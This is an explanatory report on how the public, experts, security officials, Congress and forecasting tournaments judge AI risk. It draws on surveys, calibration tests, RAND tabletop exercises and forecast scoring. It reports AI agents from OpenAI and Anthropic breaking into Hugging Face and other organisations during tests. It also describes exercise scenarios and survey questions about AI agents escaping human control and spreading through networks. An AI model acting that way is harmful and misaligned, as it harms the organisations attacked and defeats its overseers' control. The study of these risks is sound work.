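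A doctor's training doesn't tell her how often an AI agent will recommend the wrong drug, or whether a new version has fixed the problem. She can learn this from her patients only after seeing the agent handle many cases. So a nurse, a lawyer or a bank clerk can often say what would follow from an AI failure at work, but estimating the chance of that failure requires tests of the system. Combining workers' judgment with test results works best for harms that stay within one workplace. It is less useful for an AI-assisted epidemic or a system that escapes its developers' control, because nobody's job gives them experience of these events.

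### Where the public and AI experts differ

Surveys can't test comprehension in much depth, but they show where public worry differs from expert opinion. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions for the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They ran the surveys between August and October 2024, so the answers predate two years of rapid change in AI.

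| Share who say that | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| They are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| They are highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| They are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
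| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

The public is much gloomier than experts overall, but the two groups are about equally concerned about false information and bias, and experts are almost twice as likely to expect job losses for truck drivers. General fear of AI among the public doesn't easily explain that last difference. Experts may know more about self-driving vehicles, or they may be overconfident about how soon companies will use them. The forecast covers 20 years, so nobody can yet say which group is right.

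The researchers defined experts as people who had written for or presented at one of 21 AI conferences and whose work related to AI. Some of the conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so an expert might be a philosopher who has never trained a model. Few would have professional knowledge of trucking or the labour market. Experts also have a stake in the technology, since 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

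Rowe and Wright warned that differences between experts and laypeople may reflect who the experts are. Experts' views did vary by sex, with 63% of the men expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Sex can't explain the whole gap between experts and the public, though, because only 22% of men in the general public expected the same. Experts' views also varied by employer. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector, so the overall expert result on that question depends on how many of each a poll includes.

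McClain and colleagues found that 79% of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, but only 27% of the public said they did. People may not recognise the AI in their email filters and social media feeds. But the study didn't measure actual use, so the experts may have overestimated it.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns

Some critics object to catastrophic scenarios because of their effect on readers, whether or not the scenarios are plausible. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an essay on how societies assess risk, discusses a *Nature* editorial that made this objection. The editors wanted people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. They assumed that people have a limited amount of concern, so those who fear extinction will worry less about biased algorithms.

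*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate social harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

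This is a little surprising, since human extinction by AI would probably score high on Slovic's measures of dread and unfamiliarity. People may regard extinction as dreadful but too unlikely to worry about, or they may find it hard to imagine. Asking people how concerned they are can't separate these explanations, because concern depends on both how bad an outcome would be and how probable it seems.

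The experiments also don't address part of the critics' argument. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, and the evidence supports little more than that. Reading a few headlines doesn't force anyone to choose between risks, but legislatures have limited time for hearings and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Catastrophic scenarios could still displace other subjects there, even if each reader can worry about both.

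Campaigners have drawn a different lesson from the public's preference for nearby concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health work better. They tested messages on 1,063 people to support this. One reason they give is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. If that is right, people may discount catastrophic scenarios partly because they underestimate the pace of AI progress, and therefore how likely those scenarios are. A scenario about jobs would get more of their attention without correcting that error.

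### Questions that experts can't settle

There is no reason to expect experts to answer questions of value better than anyone else. Someone who has studied automation may be better at predicting whether AI will eliminate most trucking jobs, but whether cheaper freight is worth the loss of those jobs is a question of value. If an expert cares less about job losses than the public does, that doesn't mean the public is mistaken. How much risk to accept for faster medical research, and who should bear it, are also questions of value.

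Who should be responsible for AI harms is partly a question that technical facts cannot settle. When Li and colleagues asked participants who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 48.9% named governments and regulators, 46.7% named AI companies and 11.6% named users. Many named more than one group, and 29.5% described the task as a shared effort.

A value judgement can still rest on a mistaken belief, though. One participant in that study described AI as unbiased and based on facts. Someone who believes this may see no need for rules against biased hiring software, but might change their mind after seeing evidence of bias, even if their values stayed the same. The objection to judging laypeople against experts therefore applies to their value judgements but not to the factual beliefs behind them. Most survey questions about worry or regulation mix values with factual beliefs, so a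 gap between the public and experts could come from a difference in either.

Deliberative polling tries to deal with this by informing people before asking for their considered view. Organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab polled about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States this way on how chatbots should behave. After the discussions, majorities in all four countries were willing to let chatbots draw on a user's past conversations and act in humanlike ways, provided users were told.

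Those are judgements about acceptable design, which an informed public is well placed to make, although Meta had a commercial interest in the answers. Participants weren't asked to estimate the probability of a cyberattack or an epidemic. A change of opinion after a briefing doesn't show that people became more accurate, since a slanted briefing would change opinions too. To test accuracy, organisers would have to include factual questions with known answers in both surveys and give the same surveys to a comparison group that received no briefing.

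## Tests and observation of policymakers

Unlike participants in deliberative polls, national security officials have taken a test with known answers and a comparison group. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 officials between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at one of four military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most groups, more than 90% took part, so the sample isn't just people who enjoy forecasting.

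### How well officials judge probabilities

Officials in each survey judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The statements covered military, economic and political affairs, and none that Friedman quotes is about AI. The study therefore tests how officials handle probabilities and does not measure their knowledge of AI.

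The officials were badly calibrated. Statements they thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and statements they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, where lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. If 57% of a group of statements are true, forecasting 90% for each gives an expected score of (0.90 − 0.57)² + 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.354, while forecasting 60% gives about 0.246 with the same knowledge.

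Friedman compared one group of national security officials with 775 people recruited online who took the same survey, and the two groups were about equally overconfident. Officials who used words instead of numbers were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were given was true. In one experiment, half of them estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. Support theory doesn't explain this, because it predicts a total of 100% for two possibilities. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine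 how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or that they tend to agree with statements they are given.

This matters for threat scenarios because an official usually reads about one possibility at a time. In Friedman's example, American analysts in 2002 asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, and concluded that it was. The tubes were for conventional rockets. Asking what the tubes were for would have led the analysts to consider both explanations. The equivalent for AI might be to ask what caused a sudden rise in cyberattacks, rather than whether AI did.

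### Two minutes of training

Before they started, Friedman told 689 randomly chosen officials that earlier groups had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. He also showed them a graph of the earlier results. The officials spent about two minutes on this material. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who didn't see it.

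The improvement is large for two minutes of training, but a Brier score of 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 officials would have scored by answering 50% every time. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution, so the training made officials less confident but not much better at telling true statements from false ones. He tested them in the same sitting as the training, and the effect may not last.

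His general advice is to treat something that seems unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. This makes sense for the kind of questions he asked, where about a third of the statements that officials rated at 10% were true. It would be bad advice for catastrophes, because an official who thinks the yearly risk of an AI-assisted epidemic is 0.3% shouldn't raise it to 40% on the grounds that officials are overconfident about defence spending. The right correction depends on how often statements of that type turn out to be true, which nobody knows for new AI threats.

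The results also reflect quick intuitions. Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and real decisions pass through colleagues and superiors. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident. In a preprint of his article, Friedman suggests that an organisation may correct its members' overconfidence, and even overcorrect it. Legislators often speak within hours of a news story, without such review, so the survey may be a better guide to their judgments than to those of intelligence agencies.

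### Asking officials about AI directly

A newer survey covers AI, but its answers cannot be scored for accuracy. For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% had served in the US government and more than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they knew more about the subject than most officials. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%.

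The spread of the answers is more informative than the median. A quarter of respondents answered 15% or lower, and a quarter answered 75% or higher. No probability is less than 30 percentage points from both figures, so at least a quarter of these practitioners were off by 30 points or more, unless they had different events in mind. That is quite possible, since "outside human control" could mean anything from one runaway program to humanity permanently losing power.

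In the foreword, a retired general and the head of the institute that ran the survey write that this community has "largely gotten right" its verdict on AI. The survey can't support that claim, because it records what practitioners believe and the ten years in question have not passed.

### Exercises with officials

In a tabletop exercise, players take on roles in an invented crisis and discuss what to do. Girven, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine AI scenarios there by October 2025. The players spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours on them.

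*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, beginning in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human control and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

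The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move on Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response in the second. Players therefore looked for steps that would help in every case, such as isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

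They also didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, whether the government could order a mass shutdown, or whether it could shut down only the riskiest machines. Many doubted that any response would work once the agents had spread, and said the time to prepare was before the attack.

Of the 50 players RAND counted in its exercises with officials, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied by run. The third had one government staff member among twelve players, while all eleven players in the fourth had served in government. Smith and colleagues mostly report what "participants" said, so it is often unclear whether an official or an analyst had a particular idea.

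RAND's European exercises are better evidence about officials. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

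These officials spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding, because no one had agreed beforehand when a series of cyberattacks would count as a national crisis. They also couldn't assess the model independently, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. More skill at judging scenarios wouldn't have fixed that, because the developer had the information and a reason to play down the danger.

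In a third scenario, the difficulty was a factual question that specialists also dispute. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs in which 119 officials, analysts and subject experts faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Their advice depended partly on whether AI is "a force multiplier or a game changer" for biological threats, a question about uplift that can't be answered in two hours of discussion.

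### Why an exercise can't score accuracy

An exercise shows what players assume, argue about and wish they knew, but not whether their judgements are right, because the designers wrote the outcome. For example, a player in the Robot Insurgency scenario might blame China in the first turn. The script later reveals that AI agents were responsible, but the player may still have made the better guess. At least as of 2025, a large cyberattack in the real world was more likely to come from a state than from a rogue AI system.

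The players also don't have to decide whether the scenario is plausible. The facilitator tells them that the attack has happened, and a player who kept objecting that it never would happen would disrupt the exercise. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show that they believe the scenario. The exercise might even change what they believe, since detail makes a story seem more probable and a crisis that people act out for two hours has a lot of detail.

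RAND could use this format to score players by having them write down a probability for each suspect before the second turn, and by varying the clues and the culprit between runs. The scores would show whether players respond sensibly to evidence, but not whether they can tell how likely such an attack is.

### Congress before and after a resignation

Members of Congress say what worries them about AI, though they don't take calibration tests in public. According to the Associated Press, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives, academics and policy experts in April 2026. Members asked about federal workers giving government data to chatbots, pornographic images of real people, energy use, and AI systems that might refuse to take lethal action for the military. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how districts could attract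 AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place.

Several of them were already worried about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected customers because of its hacking ability. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and added that the government should fund safety research.

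Crane asked what the witness believed, and the exchange produced little more than an opinion. If he had asked how an AI system could cause destruction on that scale, and which step was the hardest, he could have checked the answer with other witnesses. A member needs no technical training to ask these questions, and an answer of "I don't know" would also have been useful.

Real incidents occurred over the next five months. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, announced that he had quit. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

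| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its models' three break-ins |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood, publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| Week before Coxon's post | Two House Democrats, Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, discuss a select committee on AI with their party's leader |
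| 8 September | Coxon posts his warning |
| 9 September | Members announce a burst of proposals, and Senator Richard Blumenthal writes to OpenAI about the attack |
| 14 September | Congress returns from recess, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demands a classified briefing |

The July and August dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Anadolu Agency and Fortune. The September dates come from Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, and from The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

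The surge in congressional concern seems to have depended on who gave the warning. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action after Coxon's post. Blumenthal's letter about the attack came one day after the post, but eight weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and two weeks after the detailed reports. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told OpenAI that week that his subcommittee was investigating the attack. The recess is a poor explanation for the delay, because members were still away when Coxon posted.

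But the incidents may have made Coxon's warning that AI could escape control easier to believe, because hundreds of agents had already broken into a company. He might have had much less effect in June. Lieu and Foster were discussing a committee before he said anything, and the election on 3 November gave members their own reasons to speak up. A count of members' statements after each disclosure would be better evidence than a list of dates.

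Coxon's post had more effect than the Hugging Face attack, which is odd because the post contained less to judge. The attack had an actor, a route and an outcome, and investigators had published reports on it. Coxon's sentence has an outcome and a deadline but no route. It is mainly a claim about what AI developers believe, and some of his former colleagues confirmed it. The developers' belief is some evidence, since they see systems that the public doesn't, but it doesn't show that they can forecast extinction, which nobody has a record of doing.

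### How members judged the warning

Both alarmed and unalarmed members relied heavily on clues about the source. Coxon had given up his shares in Anthropic to speak out, which is a good reason to think he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary stuff" on television. He also shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that warn about AI. Coxon said the decision was his own. Coordination would have shown only that he wanted publicity.

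One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. Discounting such predictions is a reasonable rule of thumb because most predictions of doom have failed, but like always predicting no change, it would miss the first real catastrophe.

Others urged restraint without saying the danger was small. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that an emergency session to regulate AI would make the United States lose the race with China. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said that AI needed to flourish. Yet he had introduced a bill with Lieu that would make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. Both were weighing the drawbacks of acting, so their caution is little evidence of how they judged the threat.

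The alarmed members disagreed about what to do, and each remedy fits some threats better than others. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning systems more intelligent than any person. Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill that would have government experts test models for nuclear and biological risks. Lieu's kill switch would help with a system that runs on its developer's computers, but it would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded or agents that have already copied themselves elsewhere. The players in RAND's exercises ran into both problems, and members could raise them without knowing how a model works.

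By 14 September there was no agreement. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Johnson favoured a "partnership" with AI companies, while critics of talks in the Senate said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

### Where legislators get technical advice

Most members of Congress rely on their staff, who are often generalists themselves. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction.

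Fellowships and training programmes provide some of the expertise that policymakers lack. Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff, TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Critics say these programmes too often have links to the technology industry. Companies also brief members directly and lobby them. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, though only part of that concerned AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

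Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee chairs, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. In 1995 the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich cut off the office's funding, then $22 million a year, as part of a push for smaller government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a technology team in 2019 to take over some of the work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team only "better than nothing", though it has grown from 49 people to more than 100.

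### The case for in-house experts

In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, the commentator Max Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild the office because it gave members a source of information besides the industry. He writes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, thinks a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year, which is a very small share of the federal budget.

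Legislators may not need to understand AI in depth themselves, because they can rely on advisers for technical matters. They already write laws on medicines and nuclear power without being pharmacologists or engineers. An anonymous Democrat made a version of this argument, saying that it "would be a waste" for staff to learn about AI in depth when a select committee could do it for them.

That division of labour is sensible, but members still have to choose their advisers, and a member who can't judge an argument about AI may be no better at judging an adviser. In other fields, advisers' track records help. For example, anyone can compare the Congressional Budget Office's published forecasts with what happened. People who advise Congress on AI catastrophes have no such record. Members could start one by asking every witness to make a few predictions for the next year, with specific dates,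 although accurate predictions wouldn't prove that a witness is right about long-run risk.

An office inside Congress would be most useful for explaining how an attack works, which steps are hard, and what a company has left out of its briefing. It would be less useful for estimating probabilities, because its staff would be specialists, and the political experts in Tetlock's study did little better than chance at forecasting events months or years ahead. The office could improve on a single specialist's guess by running structured panels, which combine numerical estimates from several people under set rules.

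Reports alone also wouldn't solve the European officials' problem of depending on the developer for the facts. To solve it, a government needs people who can test the models. Britain has tried to recruit them by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. Congress can't match the industry's salaries, but Kosar argues that it needs only people who know considerably more than the average member, not leading experts.

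The evidence that such an office improves legislators' judgement is thin. Supporters of the old office point to its reports and reputation, but neither shows that members who read the reports were right more often. Germany's parliament kept a similar office and had a study of generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's launch. To find out whether German legislators now judge AI threats better than American legislators, researchers would have to give both groups a test like Friedman's, with questions about AI.

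## Forecasting tournaments that compare the public, superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has given specialists, superforecasters and members of the public a scored test on AI. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast long-run threats to humanity and many nearer events whose outcomes would be known within a few years. Nobody seems to have given legislators such a test.

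The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The superforecasters had earned that label by accurately forecasting things like the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold, usually no more than two years ahead. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks in general.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes the format in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team saw what the other teams had predicted. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words of explanation.

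The organisers spent about six months defining the questions, because "AI risk" can mean anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. All participants forecast these risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

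Paying people for accuracy is difficult when a question won't be resolved until 2100, or when one of the possible outcomes is that nobody survives to be paid. The organisers therefore paid for other things, including the explanations that teammates voted most useful. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants guess what the other experts and superforecasters will predict and score better the closer they get. The method assumes that someone who understands a question well should be able to anticipate other careful people's forecasts. But it also rewards familiarity with the other forecasters. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years.

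### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median probability that an event will happen by 2100. The experts for each risk are the specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
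| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | About 0.004% | About 0.004% |

The last row counts against the theory that experts give higher numbers for everything. Scientists know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and with that base rate available, the two groups agreed. In a 2023 essay on the tournament, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points to similar agreement on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization will declare emergencies. The groups disagreed about events that have never happened, which include most AI threat scenarios.

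Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a representative sample. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction, and some think AI is the most likely cause. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were just wrong and the questions weren't worth their time. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

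Participants who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear war as high. This seems to reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is, since knowledge of AI can't easily explain the pattern. A person can hold such a belief without knowing anything about language models.

### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at estimating probabilities would produce better forecasts than either group could make alone. The median AI expert's estimate of the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the median superforecaster's fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This narrowed the gap from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

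Karger puts little weight even on this, because participants influenced one another, which undermines the usual test of statistical significance, and because news about AI safety during those months may have reassured the experts. In some of the arguments he describes, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. In more productive exchanges, someone pointed out an overlooked fact and the other person changed their forecast.

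Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were mostly looking for evidence to support their existing views, which is easier to do when no outcome will soon show who was wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Another possible explanation is that people got tired. In the comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one commenter gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads, where people reply at different times, were adequate for discussing the subject.

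Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions (59). In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with, though he saw only a small part of the tournament. Many superforecasters told him that recent AI progress was a familiar kind of hype. His one success was with a person who thought nobody knew how an AI could understand cause and effect. That person softened their position after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation.

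The tournament is therefore fairly weak evidence that good arguments can't change people's minds about AI. It is better evidence that bringing experts and generalists together and paying them to persuade each other isn't enough. A later project with 22 people who disagreed even more sharply (20% against 0.12%) had little more success.

### How the public's answers depended on the question

The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited online. Their median answer was 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between the experts' and the superforecasters', and Karger at first thought he could have "just asked random people on the internet" instead of running the tournament.

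He then gave the same people a list of unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. This time the median estimate was 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for any cause. The estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of about 600,000, although nobody had told them anything about AI.

The second set of answers isn't necessarily more considered than the first. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people just chose the lowest number left. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked whatever available number expressed it. The first set has the opposite problem of skewing high, since people who answer in percentages rarely think of going far below 1%.

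Officials can also give much higher estimates than the median expert. Karger paraphrases an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of it causing human extinction at around 15%. That is about five times the median AI expert's estimate in the tournament.

Comparing an unlikely event with a known risk can also help people estimate its probability. In the podcast, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. One person's good guess doesn't prove much, and stings and allergies are more familiar than an AI catastrophe. As of 2024, the institute hadn't tried the list of unlikely events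 on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knows how much their estimates would change. Until someone tests this, a poll of the public's probability of an AI disaster mostly measures the effect of how the pollster asked the question.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-run questions on AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology had known answers. The institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it treats different dates as separate questions.

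In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's forecasts of events only two or three years ahead. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, a level that would have ranked about 97th out of 100 in the tournament.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, even though the institute counted experts only on questions in their own field. Since superforecasters usually have no training in the subjects they forecast, a non-expert seems able to match specialists on questions of this kind. However, the superforecasters had help from those specialists, working on teams with them for weeks before finishing their forecasts.

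It is harder to say how much of the public's deficit comes from a lack of skill, because the tournament participants had months to work, cash prizes and colleagues to argue with, while the public answered a survey. A fairer test would give ordinary people the same conditions and measure the remaining gap.

#### The trend line as a rival

Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, failed to beat two mechanical rules. One is to predict no change. The other, trend extrapolation, is to predict that recent change will continue at the same rate. For example, if the score on some test has risen by 10 points a year, the prediction is another 10 points next year.

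Any legislator's assistant can extend a trend line in a few minutes, which makes it a useful minimum standard for forecasts. If a witness's past forecasts were no more accurate than the trend line, the witness may still be worth hearing on how an attack works, but a committee could have forecast just as well by extending the trend itself.

Trend extrapolation needs a series of past measurements, and there is none for AI catastrophes. The forecaster also has to choose what kind of trend to project. If a measure of AI ability went from 1 to 2 to 4 over three years, it would reach 14 in another five years by rising 2 a year, but 128 by doubling every year. Three data points aren't enough to show which projection is right. Trend extrapolation also did well in the tournament partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Like the no-change rule, it can't predict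 when a trend will break.

Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the median is usually closer to the truth than a typical individual's forecast. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Using the median of many forecasts rather than one person's made much more difference than choosing between superforecasters and experts. This gives someone organising a hearing a reason to collect forecasts from ten witnesses rather than search for the best one.

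A median can't remove an error that most people share, however, and on AI they shared one.

### What four AI questions can show

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual results on four tests. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

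| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters in all four rows. This is weaker evidence that they understand AI better if the four results are not independent.

If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios. The experts' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters' on MATH, 3.5 times on MMLU, 2.2 times on QuALITY and 3.7 times on the Olympiad:

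2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups would end up favouring the experts by 65 to 1. But all four tests measure the same kind of system, and large language models improved faster than people expected at mathematics, general knowledge and reading at about the same time. If all four results reflect a single surprise, the right ratio is closer to 24.6 / 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between these two figures, probably nearer the lower one, since two of the four tests are about mathematics.

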